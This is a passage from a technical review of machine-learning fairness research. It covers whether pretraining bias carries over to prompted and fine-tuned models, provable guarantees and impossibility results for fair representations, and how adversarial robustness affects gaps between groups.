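A model can stereotype a group and still work well for its members. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) make this point with a thought experiment in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. Four groups who speak the same language live in the north, east, south and west. Southerners often use the word "northern" in negative remarks, so a classifier trained on everyone's remarks learns to treat the word as a sign of negative sentiment. This doesn't make the classifier less accurate on northerners' remarks, because northerners never use the word.

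If a developer removes that association to be fair to northerners, the classifier misses some of the southerners' negative remarks, so it works less well for southerners. It works no better for northerners, because they never used the word "northern". The correction would help northerners as users only if they used the word more often than other people, or differently.

Cabello and colleagues cite evidence that people often talk more about other groups than about their own. On Chinese social media, for instance, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since members of the targeted group use them differently from everyone else.

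Cabello and colleagues also compared the two kinds of bias in 13 language models. Upstream, they used three association scores, including one based on log probabilities like that of Steed and colleagues. Downstream, they measured how often a model's first guess for a missing word matched the word that women or men had chosen. The RoBERTa base model had one of the largest log-probability scores but one of the smallest gaps in match rate between women and men. They report only the signs of their correlations, but their published scores give a correlation of about −0.04 between the size of the log-probability bias and the size of the gap.

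The upstream scores also disagreed here. For one version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the log-probability score showed a skew towards women and another score showed a skew towards men, and both skews were statistically significant.

These results don't directly support those of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who measured errors on sentences *about* women and men, whereas Cabello and colleagues measured how well a model serves women and men as users. Reducing stereotypes may be worthwhile for the people a text describes even if it doesn't make the model more accurate for them as users. Choosing a measure is still a problem. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an association score can change while downstream behaviour stays the same.

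### One measure before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues avoided mismatched measures by using the same one on both sides. They tested four instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024 on WinoBias. For each occupation, they calculated

selection bias = how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female

If a model picks "carpenter" in 80% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female one, the selection bias is +50 percentage points. Averaging the absolute values over all 40 occupations gives the model's overall bias.

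The researchers measured intrinsic bias by having the model continue sentences through next-word prediction. They then turned the same sentences into multiple-choice questions. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, and a few-shot prompt puts three solved examples before it. The correlations compare the model's bias for each occupation under prompting with its intrinsic bias for that occupation.

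| Model | Intrinsic bias | Zero-shot bias | Few-shot bias | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87% | 27.79% | 25.72% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96% | 9.88% | 11.18% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46% | 28.23% | 27.07% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06% | – | 29.15% | – | 0.98 |

(The published zero-shot figures for Mistral are identical to those for Llama 3 8B, probably because of a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

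Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that bias transfers strongly under prompting. Their correlations are far higher than those in the earlier studies. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues told the models either to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny, and the correlation with intrinsic bias stayed at 0.92 or above in both cases.

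To study other kinds of bias, Sivakumar and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B questions about different social groups. They compared how often the model picked a group in answer to negative questions, such as who was a rude guest, with how often it did so for non-negative ones. The correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

These figures are less informative than the ones for occupations because each category contains only a few groups. Age, for example, has two, old and non-old. The researchers ran each prompted test five times, but each group's intrinsic score was the same every time, so the correlation for age is calculated from just two clusters of points. It will be close to 1 whenever the two groups stay in the same order and the repeated runs vary little.

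### The pattern of bias and the amount of bias

In Llama 3 70B, zero-shot prompting cut the average bias by more than half, from 21.96% to 9.88%, yet the correlation was 0.94. This is possible because correlation ignores scale. Suppose the selection biases for three occupations are +60, +40 and −20 points, and a prompt halves them to +30, +20 and −10. The average size of the bias falls from 40 points to 20, but the correlation is exactly 1. The model still treats the same occupations as male or female, and their biases keep the same relative sizes.

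The correlation with intrinsic bias can also fall while average bias rises. In one experiment, Sivakumar and colleagues put reversed stereotypes before the question, telling the model that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. In Llama 3 70B, the correlation fell from 0.94 to −0.80, but the average bias rose from 9.88% to 28.96% because the model had largely swapped one set of stereotypes for another. Judged by the correlation alone, this could look like a great success. In Llama 3 8B, the same prompt reduced the average bias from 27.79% to 18.05%, with a correlation of −0.62.

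People affected by a model's decisions would usually care more about the amount of bias than about its pattern, but the amount carries over much less consistently. Llama 3 8B has the highest intrinsic bias of the four models, but with few-shot prompts it is less biased than Falcon and Mistral.

Some of the reduction may also come from the test format. The multiple-choice questions offer "Unknown" as an answer, which is correct for the ambiguous half of the sentences, but next-word prediction has no such option. In Llama 3 70B, most of the reduction came from the ambiguous sentences, where bias dropped from 38.37% to 17.09%. So two tests that use the same formula aren't necessarily equivalent.

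The distinction between pattern and amount also explains some of the disagreement between studies. Cao and colleagues tested whether models with larger differences between groups upstream also have larger differences downstream. The study of CLIP models that found no significant correlation in 28 tests used the same kind of comparison. Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether a single model associates the same occupations with men or women upstream and downstream. This second kind of test can show a high correlation even when the first shows none.

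The first kind of test can miss something too, namely a change in which group is worst off. Cao and colleagues summarised each model by the variance of its scores across groups. If three groups score 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 3, 2 and 1 in another, the variance is the same.

### Why the prompting results do not settle the matter

A correlation across occupations can arise without transfer. The intrinsic biases of these models, like those of many other systems trained on English text, closely follow the numbers of men and women in each occupation in the United States. One model's intrinsic bias might therefore correlate strongly with another model's behaviour without any transfer between the two. Sivakumar and colleagues do not report that comparison, and they say they make no claim about cause. Steed and colleagues had already found that a network without pretraining ended up with nearly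 the same pattern of occupational bias as RoBERTa.

A causal link is still likely under prompting, because the same weights produce both sets of answers. But the experiment cannot show what fine-tuning would do, because prompting leaves every weight unchanged and three examples give a model little opportunity to learn a new pattern.

Sivakumar and colleagues come closest to testing fine-tuning by comparing two base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Average intrinsic bias fell slightly, from 40.87% to 34.06% in Mistral and from 30.93% to 29.46% in Falcon. The pattern of bias stayed almost the same, with correlations between the base and tuned versions of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The researchers suspect that the instruction data included examples meant to reduce bias. Fine-tuning for one task, such as choosing job applicants, could change bias much more than general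 instruction tuning did, in either direction.

They also replaced the outputs of Mistral's ten most biased attention heads with their average values, which lowered intrinsic bias from 34.06% to 26.95%. They report only this intrinsic result. Prompting the altered model could have provided a causal test by showing whether its prompted bias fell as well.

### Names and nationalities in summaries

*When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023) provides stronger evidence of a pattern that persists after real fine-tuning. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues studied BART and PEGASUS, two language models that other developers had fine-tuned to summarise news articles.

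1. Take the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia biography, such as that of the French sprinter Antoine Richard.
2. Replace his name with one associated with another country, such as Naoki Tsukahara, and leave everything else unchanged. The text still describes a French athlete.
3. Ask the model for a summary.
4. Count an error if the summary gives the nationality associated with the new name. In this case, BART wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo.

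To measure upstream bias, they gave the original pretrained models the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of ..." and checked how often the most probable country matched the name. This measure differs from the error rate in summaries, but both concern the link between names and nationalities.

| Origin of the inserted name | BART, upstream match | BART, errors in summaries | PEGASUS, upstream match | PEGASUS, errors in summaries |
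|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 14.33% | 2.83% | 12.33% | 0.62% |
| European | 54.50% | 13.08% | 18.50% | 1.37% |
| Asian | 71.20% | 27.10% | 44.00% | 4.57% |
| African | 35.33% | 3.66% | 15.67% | 1.60% |

Across countries, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.8 for both models. The models had probably not just memorised these people's Wikipedia pages, because names from outside Wikipedia gave similar results, with error rates of 2% for French names and 32% for Vietnamese ones.

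PEGASUS made far fewer errors, but its weaker associations may not be the reason. It copies about eight words in a row from the article on average, compared with two for BART, and copying gives a model less opportunity to invent a nationality. Fine-tuning BART on two other news collections, whose summaries stay closer to the articles, also lowered the error rates, though the rank correlations remained high (0.91 and 0.94).

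The amount of bias depended heavily on the type of fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, 12.87% of BART's summaries contained a nationality error, compared with 6.71% with adapters, which train only small added layers. For Asian names, the rate was 27.10% with full fine-tuning and 12.76% with adapters. The adapter version copied slightly less, so more copying cannot explain its lower error rates. Its summaries scored slightly lower on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries (35.11 compared with 36.38).

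This is surprising if one expects a bias to survive best when fine-tuning changes the fewest weights. One possible explanation is that the errors require both an association between a name and a country, which comes from pretraining, and a tendency to add facts that are not in the article, which may come from fine-tuning. The original fine-tuning dataset, XSum, is known for encouraging that tendency. Full fine-tuning may strengthen it more than adapters do, and so reveal more of a bias that was already present.

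Asian names still had by far the highest error rate with adapters, so the pattern again persisted even though the amount of bias changed. Unlike the occupation studies, this test uses texts that state the correct answer, so the model doesn't need to guess. But Ladhak and colleagues did not fine-tune a version of BART with weaker associations between names and countries, so they could not measure how many of the errors those associations caused.

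### What a decisive test needs

A decisive test would change the bias of a pretrained model, keep an unchanged model for comparison, and use the same measure of bias throughout. Shafahi and colleagues used the same basic design in their robustness experiments.

1. Make two copies of a pretrained model. Reduce the bias of one copy. Give the other the same amount of extra training on similar text, but without the correction. This is the control.
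2. Measure the bias of both copies.
3. Fine-tune both on the same task data with the same settings, and repeat this with several random seeds.
4. Measure both again, with exactly the same questions and answer options.

The share of the correction that survives is then

( control's bias − corrected model's bias, after fine-tuning ) / ( control's bias − corrected model's bias, before fine-tuning )

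Suppose fine-tuning changes the control's bias from 40% to 36% and the corrected model's from 10% to 30%. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 6, so a fifth of the correction survived. Without the control, a researcher might compare the final 30% with the original 40% and credit the correction with 10 points, when fine-tuning alone accounts for 4 of them. A correlation across occupations could be close to 1 in all of these comparisons, so it would not show how much the bias changed or how much of the correction survived.

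Existing studies have parts of this design. Jin and colleagues included a control with the same extra training, but they did not track the same measure from the pretrained model onwards. Arzaghi and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected models, but they used different measures before and after fine-tuning, so they could not calculate how much of the correction survived.

BERT-style classifiers were difficult to test with the same bias measure before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning replaces the head that predicts words. Researchers can give models that generate text the same questions both times. They would still need to measure gaps in error rates between groups on the task itself, since a model could pass a general test about occupations and still treat job applicants unequally.

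The task data should vary as well. In one version, gender would help predict the label. In another, it would be balanced across labels, and in a third, the texts would not mention it. Experiments on image models suggest that bias from pretraining is most likely to survive in the third case, so a result from one kind of dataset may not hold for the others.

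## What a fair representation can guarantee for a new task

Nern and colleagues proved that stable features limit how much an attack can raise the loss of a linear head. A comparable theorem holds for fairness. If two groups look nearly the same in the features, no classifier that uses only those features can give the groups very different rates of positive predictions on any task.

### A limit on the gap between groups

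Let E be any set of feature values. The total variation distance between groups A and B is the largest difference, over all such sets, in how often the two groups' features fall in E:

d = max over E of | P(g(x) ∈ E | A) − P(g(x) ∈ E | B) |

At d = 0 the two groups have identical distributions of features. At d = 1 the features reveal everyone's group.

The theorem takes two lines to prove. A classifier makes a positive prediction for some set of feature values, E⁺. Then

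gap in positive rates = | P(g(x) ∈ E⁺ | A) − P(g(x) ∈ E⁺ | B) | ≤ d

because d is the maximum over all sets, including E⁺. If d = 0.1 and 40% of group A get a positive prediction, then between 30% and 50% of group B do too. This holds for any head, even one that a developer designed to discriminate.

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, expressed the limit d in terms of how well anyone can guess a person's group from the features. If the best possible guesser has an average error rate of e across the two groups, then d = 1 − 2e. For example, if that guesser is right 55% of the time in each group, d = 0.1. In their scenario, a credit bureau prepares the features, a bank uses them and a regulator checks d. The bureau does not need to know what the bank wants to predict.

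*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proves the same limit for encoders trained with adversarial de-biasing. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) defines features as α-fair if d is at most α.

The theorem limits the difference between the two rates but not their ratio. Rates of 2% and 12% are only ten percentage points apart, but one is a sixth of the other. Those rates would fail the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80 percent rule, which compares selection rates by their ratio. McNamara and colleagues prove a separate limit on the ratio. It depends on the single feature value that reveals the most about group membership, so a few people whose features reveal their group can make the limit useless.

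### Measuring how well the features hide the group

Researchers estimate d by training a network to guess the group. If the network is right 55% of the time in each group, d is at least 0.1, but a better guesser might show that d is much larger. PGD estimates of the sensitivity score have the same weakness. McNamara and colleagues warn that someone who wants an encoder to look fair has a reason to test it with a weak guesser.

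Madras and colleagues tested whether the idea works on new tasks, using insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients. They trained an encoder against an adversary that predicted whether a patient was over 70. They then froze the encoder and, without a fairness constraint, trained small networks on its features for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had made a claim for a particular condition.

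Unfairness here is the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. Over the ten tasks, it averaged 0.26 for networks trained on the original data and 0.16 for networks trained on the frozen features. An encoder taken from a classifier with fairer predictions on the original task averaged 0.23, little better than the 0.24 for one trained without any fairness constraint. Making one classifier's predictions fair evidently leaves plenty of information about age in the features, and a new head can use it.

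Even with the best encoder, a new network predicted the age group from the features with 76.1% accuracy. Always predicting the larger group would give about 74%, so the features still contained some information about age.

Ramos and colleagues found no significant link between the biases of CLIP models before and after adaptation. They contrast results like theirs with the theory, which they take to predict that fairer features lead to fairer outcomes. The two do not really conflict, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, and that limit is informative only when d is small. If a simple classifier can tell men from women in a model's features 95% of the time, d is at least 0.9 and almost any gap is possible. The theorem does not predict which of two such models will be fairer on a task, and upstream bias scores do not measure d.

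### The cost in accuracy

In the earlier example, 30% of group A and 60% of group B have the positive label. A perfect classifier would therefore have a 30-point gap in positive prediction rates, but features with d = 0.1 allow a gap of at most 10 points, so some predictions must be wrong.

In each group, the rate of positive predictions can differ from the true rate by no more than the group's error rate. Going from one group's true rate to the other's therefore gives

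0.6 − 0.3 ≤ (error rate in A) + (gap in positive rates) + (error rate in B)

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on the sum of a classifier's error rates on two groups. The sum is at least the difference in how often the two groups' true labels are positive, minus d, where d is the most that the classifier's positive-prediction rates can differ between the groups. For example, if the true rates differ by 0.3 and d is 0.1, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.2.

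The error rates can differ between the groups. The classifier could give positive predictions to 40% of A and 50% of B, with a 10% error rate in each. It could also make no errors in A and misclassify 20% of B. If B is 5% of the population, the overall error rate is then only 1%, and a developer who looks at overall accuracy would hardly notice the errors in B.

Zhao and Gordon tested the effect on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn at least $50,000. They trained a network to predict income while training an adversary to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer. The final column gives the theoretical minimum for the gap they measured.

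| Weight on the adversary | Gap in positive rates | Sum of the two error rates | Minimum possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight to 5 cut the parity gap by almost 16 points and increased the sum of the error rates by only 2. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets a minimum for the total error rather than for the increase, because the original classifier already made many errors. Going from 5 to 50 hardly narrowed the gap but added another 6.5 points of error. The minimum barely moved, so this extra error came from the training method rather than an unavoidable conflict.

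How much such errors matter depends on what the labels record. If they record past loan decisions by prejudiced staff, some of the errors may be better decisions than the original ones. McNamara and colleagues mention biased historical decisions as a reason to prefer demographic parity, which does not depend on the labels. But if the labels record whether patients have a disease, an error may leave a sick person untreated.

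### Equal error rates need more than hidden groups

A small d does not ensure equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Suppose the only feature, z, is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups, so d = 0. In group A the label always equals z, and in group B it is always the opposite. A head that predicts z gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions, 50%. But it is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B, so the true positive rate is 100% in A and 0% in B.

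Group membership can't be inferred from the features across the whole population, but it can be among people with the same label. Madras and colleagues therefore give a second limit, which adds the total variation distance between the groups among people with positive labels to the same distance among people with negative labels. Computing it requires labels for the new task, which the provider of a pretrained model does not have.

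Shen and colleagues add a condition on how well the features predict the label. Features are β-discriminative if the total variation distance between people with positive labels and people with negative labels is at least 1 − β. They then prove that seven measures of unfairness are all at most

C · max(α, β)

where C depends on the sizes of the groups and their positive-label rates. The seven include the gaps in positive predictions, true positive rates and false positive rates, as well as measures of whether a score means the same thing in both groups. If the positive-label rates differ, α and β cannot both be zero, which is the accuracy cost in another form.

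Their result offers no useful protection on tasks that the features predict badly. Shen and colleagues consider this a minor loss because nobody is likely to deploy an inaccurate classifier, but that is less reassuring for small minorities. If group B in the example is 10% of the population, the head that predicts z is right 90% of the time overall, which might well be good enough to deploy. Then α = 0 and β = 0.2, but the gap in true positive rates is still 1, so C must be at least 5.

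Hiding the group can also help to equalize overall error rates, but only if the best rules for the two groups mostly agree. Zhao and Gordon show that the difference between two groups' error rates is at most d, plus a term for noise in the labels, plus a term for how often the two best rules disagree. In the example with z, they disagree about everyone. On Adult, the difference in error rates hardly changed, from 0.115 without the adversary to 0.106 with the adversary at a weight of 5.

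### What no fixed representation can promise

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a provider can build features once and guarantee fairness for every later use. The guarantee must cover every classifier built on those features, including one built by someone who wants to discriminate.

A fair representation cannot guarantee demographic parity if the population can change freely. If a classifier sometimes predicts yes and sometimes no, there must be people in one group who get a yes and people in the other who get a no. In a population made up half of the first set and half of the second, the groups' positive rates are 100% and 0%. Only features that are the same for everyone avoid this, and they are useless. Equalized odds fails in a similar way for any such classifier that is neither always right nor always wrong.

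This can happen only if the people within each group change. Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank branch where the ratio of applicants from the two groups differs from that in the training data. But changing that ratio alone does not affect demographic parity, which compares rates computed within each group. The proof also relies on an extreme population, so it does not show that a modest shift does much harm.

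Their main theorem keeps the population fixed and considers two different tasks. In at least one of them, the groups have different positive-label rates. Then no features can do all of the following:

- allow a perfect classifier for each task
- ensure that every classifier on the features satisfies equalized odds for the first task
- ensure the same for the second task

The reason is that features good enough for one task can be used to build a classifier for the other. Suppose the tasks are to predict who will pass a maths exam and who will pass a language exam. A classifier could predict that a student will pass maths whenever the features show that they will pass the language exam. If 80% of the women who pass maths also pass the language exam, but only 60% of the men do, this classifier's true positive rates for maths are 20 points apart. For every such classifier to be fair in both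 directions, men and women would have to pass each exam at equal rates.

The theorem needs an exception that the paper does not state. If the second task is the first with its labels swapped, a single feature equal to the first task's label is enough to predict both. Any classifier that uses only this feature is always right, always wrong or constant, so it satisfies equalized odds. The exception hardly matters in practice, since the two tasks are effectively the same.

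A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns misuse. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, so a developer who could train one for each exam would satisfy it every time. But real classifiers make errors, and even an honest developer's classifier may have higher error rates for one group than another.

A third criterion, predictive rate parity, requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in both groups. Lechner and colleagues conclude that no representation can guarantee this if the groups have different rates of positive labels, even with one task and a fixed population. With any representation, a classifier can predict yes for everyone, and its predictions are then correct in each group as often as that group's labels are positive.

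They also show that features which are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 at random, but they always agree in group A and always differ in group B. Neither feature alone reveals anything about the group, yet together they identify it perfectly. A developer who adds customer records to a provider's fair features can therefore lose the guarantee, even if the records alone contain no information about the group.

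These results still allow weaker guarantees for similar tasks. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2019), a paper on learning from several tasks at once, requires each feature to satisfy demographic parity on every training task. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that such methods provably generalize to unseen tasks when the tasks are similar enough. It is less clear whether they work well enough in practice. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) argues for testing fair representations on several downstream tasks, and leaves open whether features learned without a particular task in mind can match those learned for a specific task.

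### When the population changes

A more useful question for most developers is how much fairness they lose when the population changes somewhat. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, answer it for a classifier that moves from a source population to a target population. For the gap in false positive rates, the core of their result is

target gap ≤ source gap + change in A's negatives + change in B's negatives

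where "negatives" are the people whose true label is negative, and each change is a distance between their source and target distributions. A group's false positive rate cannot change by more than this distance. If the source gap is 2 points and the two distances are 0.05 and 0.10, the target gap is at most 17 points. The published theorem uses a distance that researchers can estimate with simple classifiers, and adds a term for sampling error. Equalized odds requires the positives to stay similar as well.

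Every group counts equally in this limit, however small. If a minority that makes up 5% of the population changes completely, the overall distribution moves by at most 0.05. A developer who compares only the overall distributions could miss a change that makes the classifier wrong about the entire minority. In one of Schumann and colleagues' artificial examples, the minority's positives and negatives swap places, and the false positive rate rises to nearly 100% for the minority while staying near 0% for the majority.

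They also used the limit to design a training method that penalizes both the source gap and the differences between source and target. On the Adult dataset, they treated race as the source attribute and gender as the target. Penalizing only the racial gap left a gender gap of 6.1 points in false positive rates. With data on 50 men and 50 women, penalizing the gender gap directly reduced it to 3.5 points, while the full method reduced it to 0.8. With 1,000 of each, the direct penalty did about as well as the full method (2.1 and 2.0 points). These are the smallest gaps found over a range of settings, so a developer who had to choose the settings in advance would probably see larger gaps.

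### When the encoder changes

If a developer fine-tunes the encoder, the total variation limit still holds for the new features, but the provider's value of d no longer applies to them. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reward features that hide the group, and it rewards features that reveal the group if this helps to predict the label. The encoder can usually recover that information from the original input. This may partly explain why corrections made before fine-tuning had such small effects in the experiments of Arzaghi and colleagues.

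McNamara et al. and Madras et al. avoid the problem because their users receive only the features, not the original data. People who download a pretrained model normally have both the encoder and their own inputs, so they aren't restricted to the provider's features.

Keeping the new features close to the old ones is not enough either. Suppose a feature is 0 for everyone, so d = 0. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.001 for group A only, d jumps to 1, because a head with a threshold of 0.0005 can separate the groups perfectly. A head with small weights could make little use of such a small difference, but the total variation limit does not depend on the weights. By contrast, the sensitivity score s(x) rises by at most 2η if fine-tuning moves each feature vector by at most η, on both original and attacked inputs.

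In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) instead keep the pretrained encoder frozen and train two sets of adapters, one for the task and one to capture the sensitive attribute. They add random noise to the output of the second set before it reaches the head, and also penalize the gap in positive predictions between groups. They report fairer predictions on two image datasets and one text dataset, with little loss of accuracy. But the training uses labels for both the task and the group, so it has to be repeated for each new task. They also acknowledge that features generally can't be made exactly independent of group.

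### How the two guarantees compare

| | Stable features | Features that hide the group |
|---|---|---|
| Main quantity | Largest feature shift under attack, s(x) | Distance between two groups' features, d |
| Applies to | A single input, or an average over many | Two groups in a population |
| Data needed | Unlabelled inputs | Inputs and group membership, plus task labels for equalized odds |
| Heads covered | Linear heads, with a weaker limit for larger weights | All heads |
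| Effect of adding other features | Shifts of s₁ and s₂ combine to at most √(s₁² + s₂²) | The guarantee can disappear |
| Conflict with a perfect classifier | Only if inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other | Whenever positive-label rates differ by more than d |

The fairness guarantee is stronger in one respect, since it covers every possible head, but it is harder to use in most others. Anyone with the encoder and some images can test stability, but fairness also depends on who is in the population, how the labels are distributed and which criterion applies. Two people can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is fair if one wants equal positive rates and the other wants equal error rates.

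The contrast is smaller in practice than the table suggests. Like d, the sensitivity score depends on the data, as Nern and colleagues found when they moved a robust ImageNet model to CIFAR-10. A provider's original score guarantees little about new images, and an original value of d guarantees equally little about new people, so the developer has to measure again on the new data. Measuring d is harder, though, because many organizations do not record who belongs to which group.

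For ordinary pretrained networks, then, the difference is largely one of degree. For a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, it is a difference in principle, because s(x) is at most Lε for every input and the limit on feature shifts therefore holds for any population. Demographic parity has no equivalent, since the first result of Lechner and colleagues shows that every non-constant classifier violates it on some population. However, most developers cannot yet benefit from this difference, because they have no useful value of L for ordinary pretrained networks.

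## Whether adversarially robust features make models fairer

Adversarially robust features are not necessarily fair. A feature extractor's output can change very little under perturbations of size up to ε and still reveal a person's gender, because photographs of two people differ by far more than ε. But adversarial training changes which parts of an image a model relies on, so starting from a robust model could narrow or widen the gaps between groups after fine-tuning.

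### Clean accuracy on new tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust models are better starting points for new tasks than standard ones, even though they are less accurate on their original task. They trained ResNets of several sizes on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, and adapted them to 12 classification tasks using only clean images. The table gives clean accuracy on six of these tasks, using the best architecture and, for robust models, the best pretraining ε.

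| Target task | Frozen features, standard | Frozen features, robust | Full fine-tuning, standard | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Stanford Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
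| Oxford Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

Over all 12 tasks, the robust models led by an average of 5.2 points with frozen features and 0.8 points with full fine-tuning. The large CIFAR gains may be somewhat inflated, because a standard ResNet-50 with frozen features reached only 78.16% on CIFAR-10 in these experiments. Shafahi and colleagues got 90.49% and found that the standard source model gave higher clean accuracy than the robust one.

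The best ε, measured as a Euclidean length, was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in one pixel, by an amount δ. A standard model can separate them however small δ is, but a robust model has learned to ignore changes smaller than ε, so it may fail if δ < ε. Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels turns each pixel into about 49, which makes the Euclidean difference between classes about seven times larger. When the researchers shrank every task's images to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with ε on the other tasks much as it did on CIFAR.

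One suggested explanation for why robustness helps is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore signals that people also ignore, so its features become more like those people use. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) supports this, since robust CLIP encoders matched human judgements of image similarity better than ordinary CLIP did. However, *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) reports that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer, and that the two sometimes correlate negatively.

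None of the 12 tasks compares groups of people, so these gains could still come with wider gaps between groups.

### Gaps between classes

Adversarial training can make a model's errors much less even across classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks at ε = 8/255 and compared the error rates for each class.

| Class | Clean error, standard model | Clean error, robust model | Error under attack, robust model |
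|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The gap in clean accuracy between cats and cars tripled, from 9.5 to 28.7 points. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so a shortage of cat images can't be the reason. Under attack, the standard model misclassified every image, so its accuracy was equal across classes only because it was zero for all of them.

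To show that this is more than a side effect of lower average accuracy, Xu and colleagues analysed two classes with Gaussian features, one more spread out than the other. For example, the easy class might have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The best threshold on clean data is then about −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard one.

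An attacker who can move every input by 1 effectively shifts the means to −1 and 1. The best threshold is then about 0.24, which is closer to the hard class. On clean inputs, the easy class's error rate falls to 1% while the hard class's rises to 19%. Average error rises by less than two percentage points, but the gap between the classes grows from 7 to 18 points.

Training with a larger ε tends to make the classes even more unequal, according to work summarised in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025). But this side effect is at least partly avoidable. *DAFA* (2024) reports a training method that raises robust accuracy for the worst CIFAR-10 class by more than nine points, with little change in the average. The method in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) makes an existing robust model much more even across classes with only two epochs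 of fine-tuning.

All these results concern object classes. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face identification system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but they did not test one. Their theorem does not directly cover this case, because it describes a threshold moving between two labels, and people from different groups can have the same label. The theorem would matter for groups if, for example, most people with the harder label belonged to one group.

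### Groups that are easier to attack

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) studied groups of people in *Fairness Through Robustness*, though with standard models. They point out that two classifiers can both be 100% accurate while one leaves 70% of one group and 30% of another vulnerable to attack, and the other leaves 30% of each vulnerable. The usual fairness measures would not distinguish them.

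They fine-tuned five ImageNet models to predict age group from faces in UTKFace, a dataset with labels for race and gender. For each face, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary, meaning the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. They then computed, for each group,

share of faces that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than τ from the boundary

and compared groups over all values of τ. Faces labelled Black tended to be less robust than others in all the models, while faces labelled Asian tended to be more robust. In one example, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 changed the prediction for a Black woman but not for a White man.

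The exact distance is impractical to compute for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it with two attacks. In 708 of 755 comparisons across five datasets, the two estimates agreed on whether a group or class was more or less robust than the rest. A third method, based on randomised smoothing, showed similar trends on UTKFace. But the score also counts misclassified faces as unsafe, so some of the measured difference may be a difference in accuracy.

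Nanda and colleagues conclude that ImageNet pretraining introduces such biases and that they can persist through fine-tuning. They found that the pretrained models already showed differences between groups after one epoch on UTKFace, whereas a network trained from scratch showed almost none. This is weak evidence because the network trained from scratch was still close to guessing after one epoch, and the pretrained models could already have learned the differences from UTKFace itself.

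Making a classifier fairer can also make it easier to attack. The review *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that fairness corrections reduce the average distance between training examples and the decision boundary. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) combined a fairness penalty with adversarial training and found it hard to achieve fairness, robustness and accuracy at the same time.

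### Why robust models can rely more on backgrounds

If small perturbations exploit misleading cues, adversarial training might be expected to make a model rely on those cues less. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show why it can do the reverse. For a linear model with weights θ that predicts a number from Gaussian features, the average squared error under attack is

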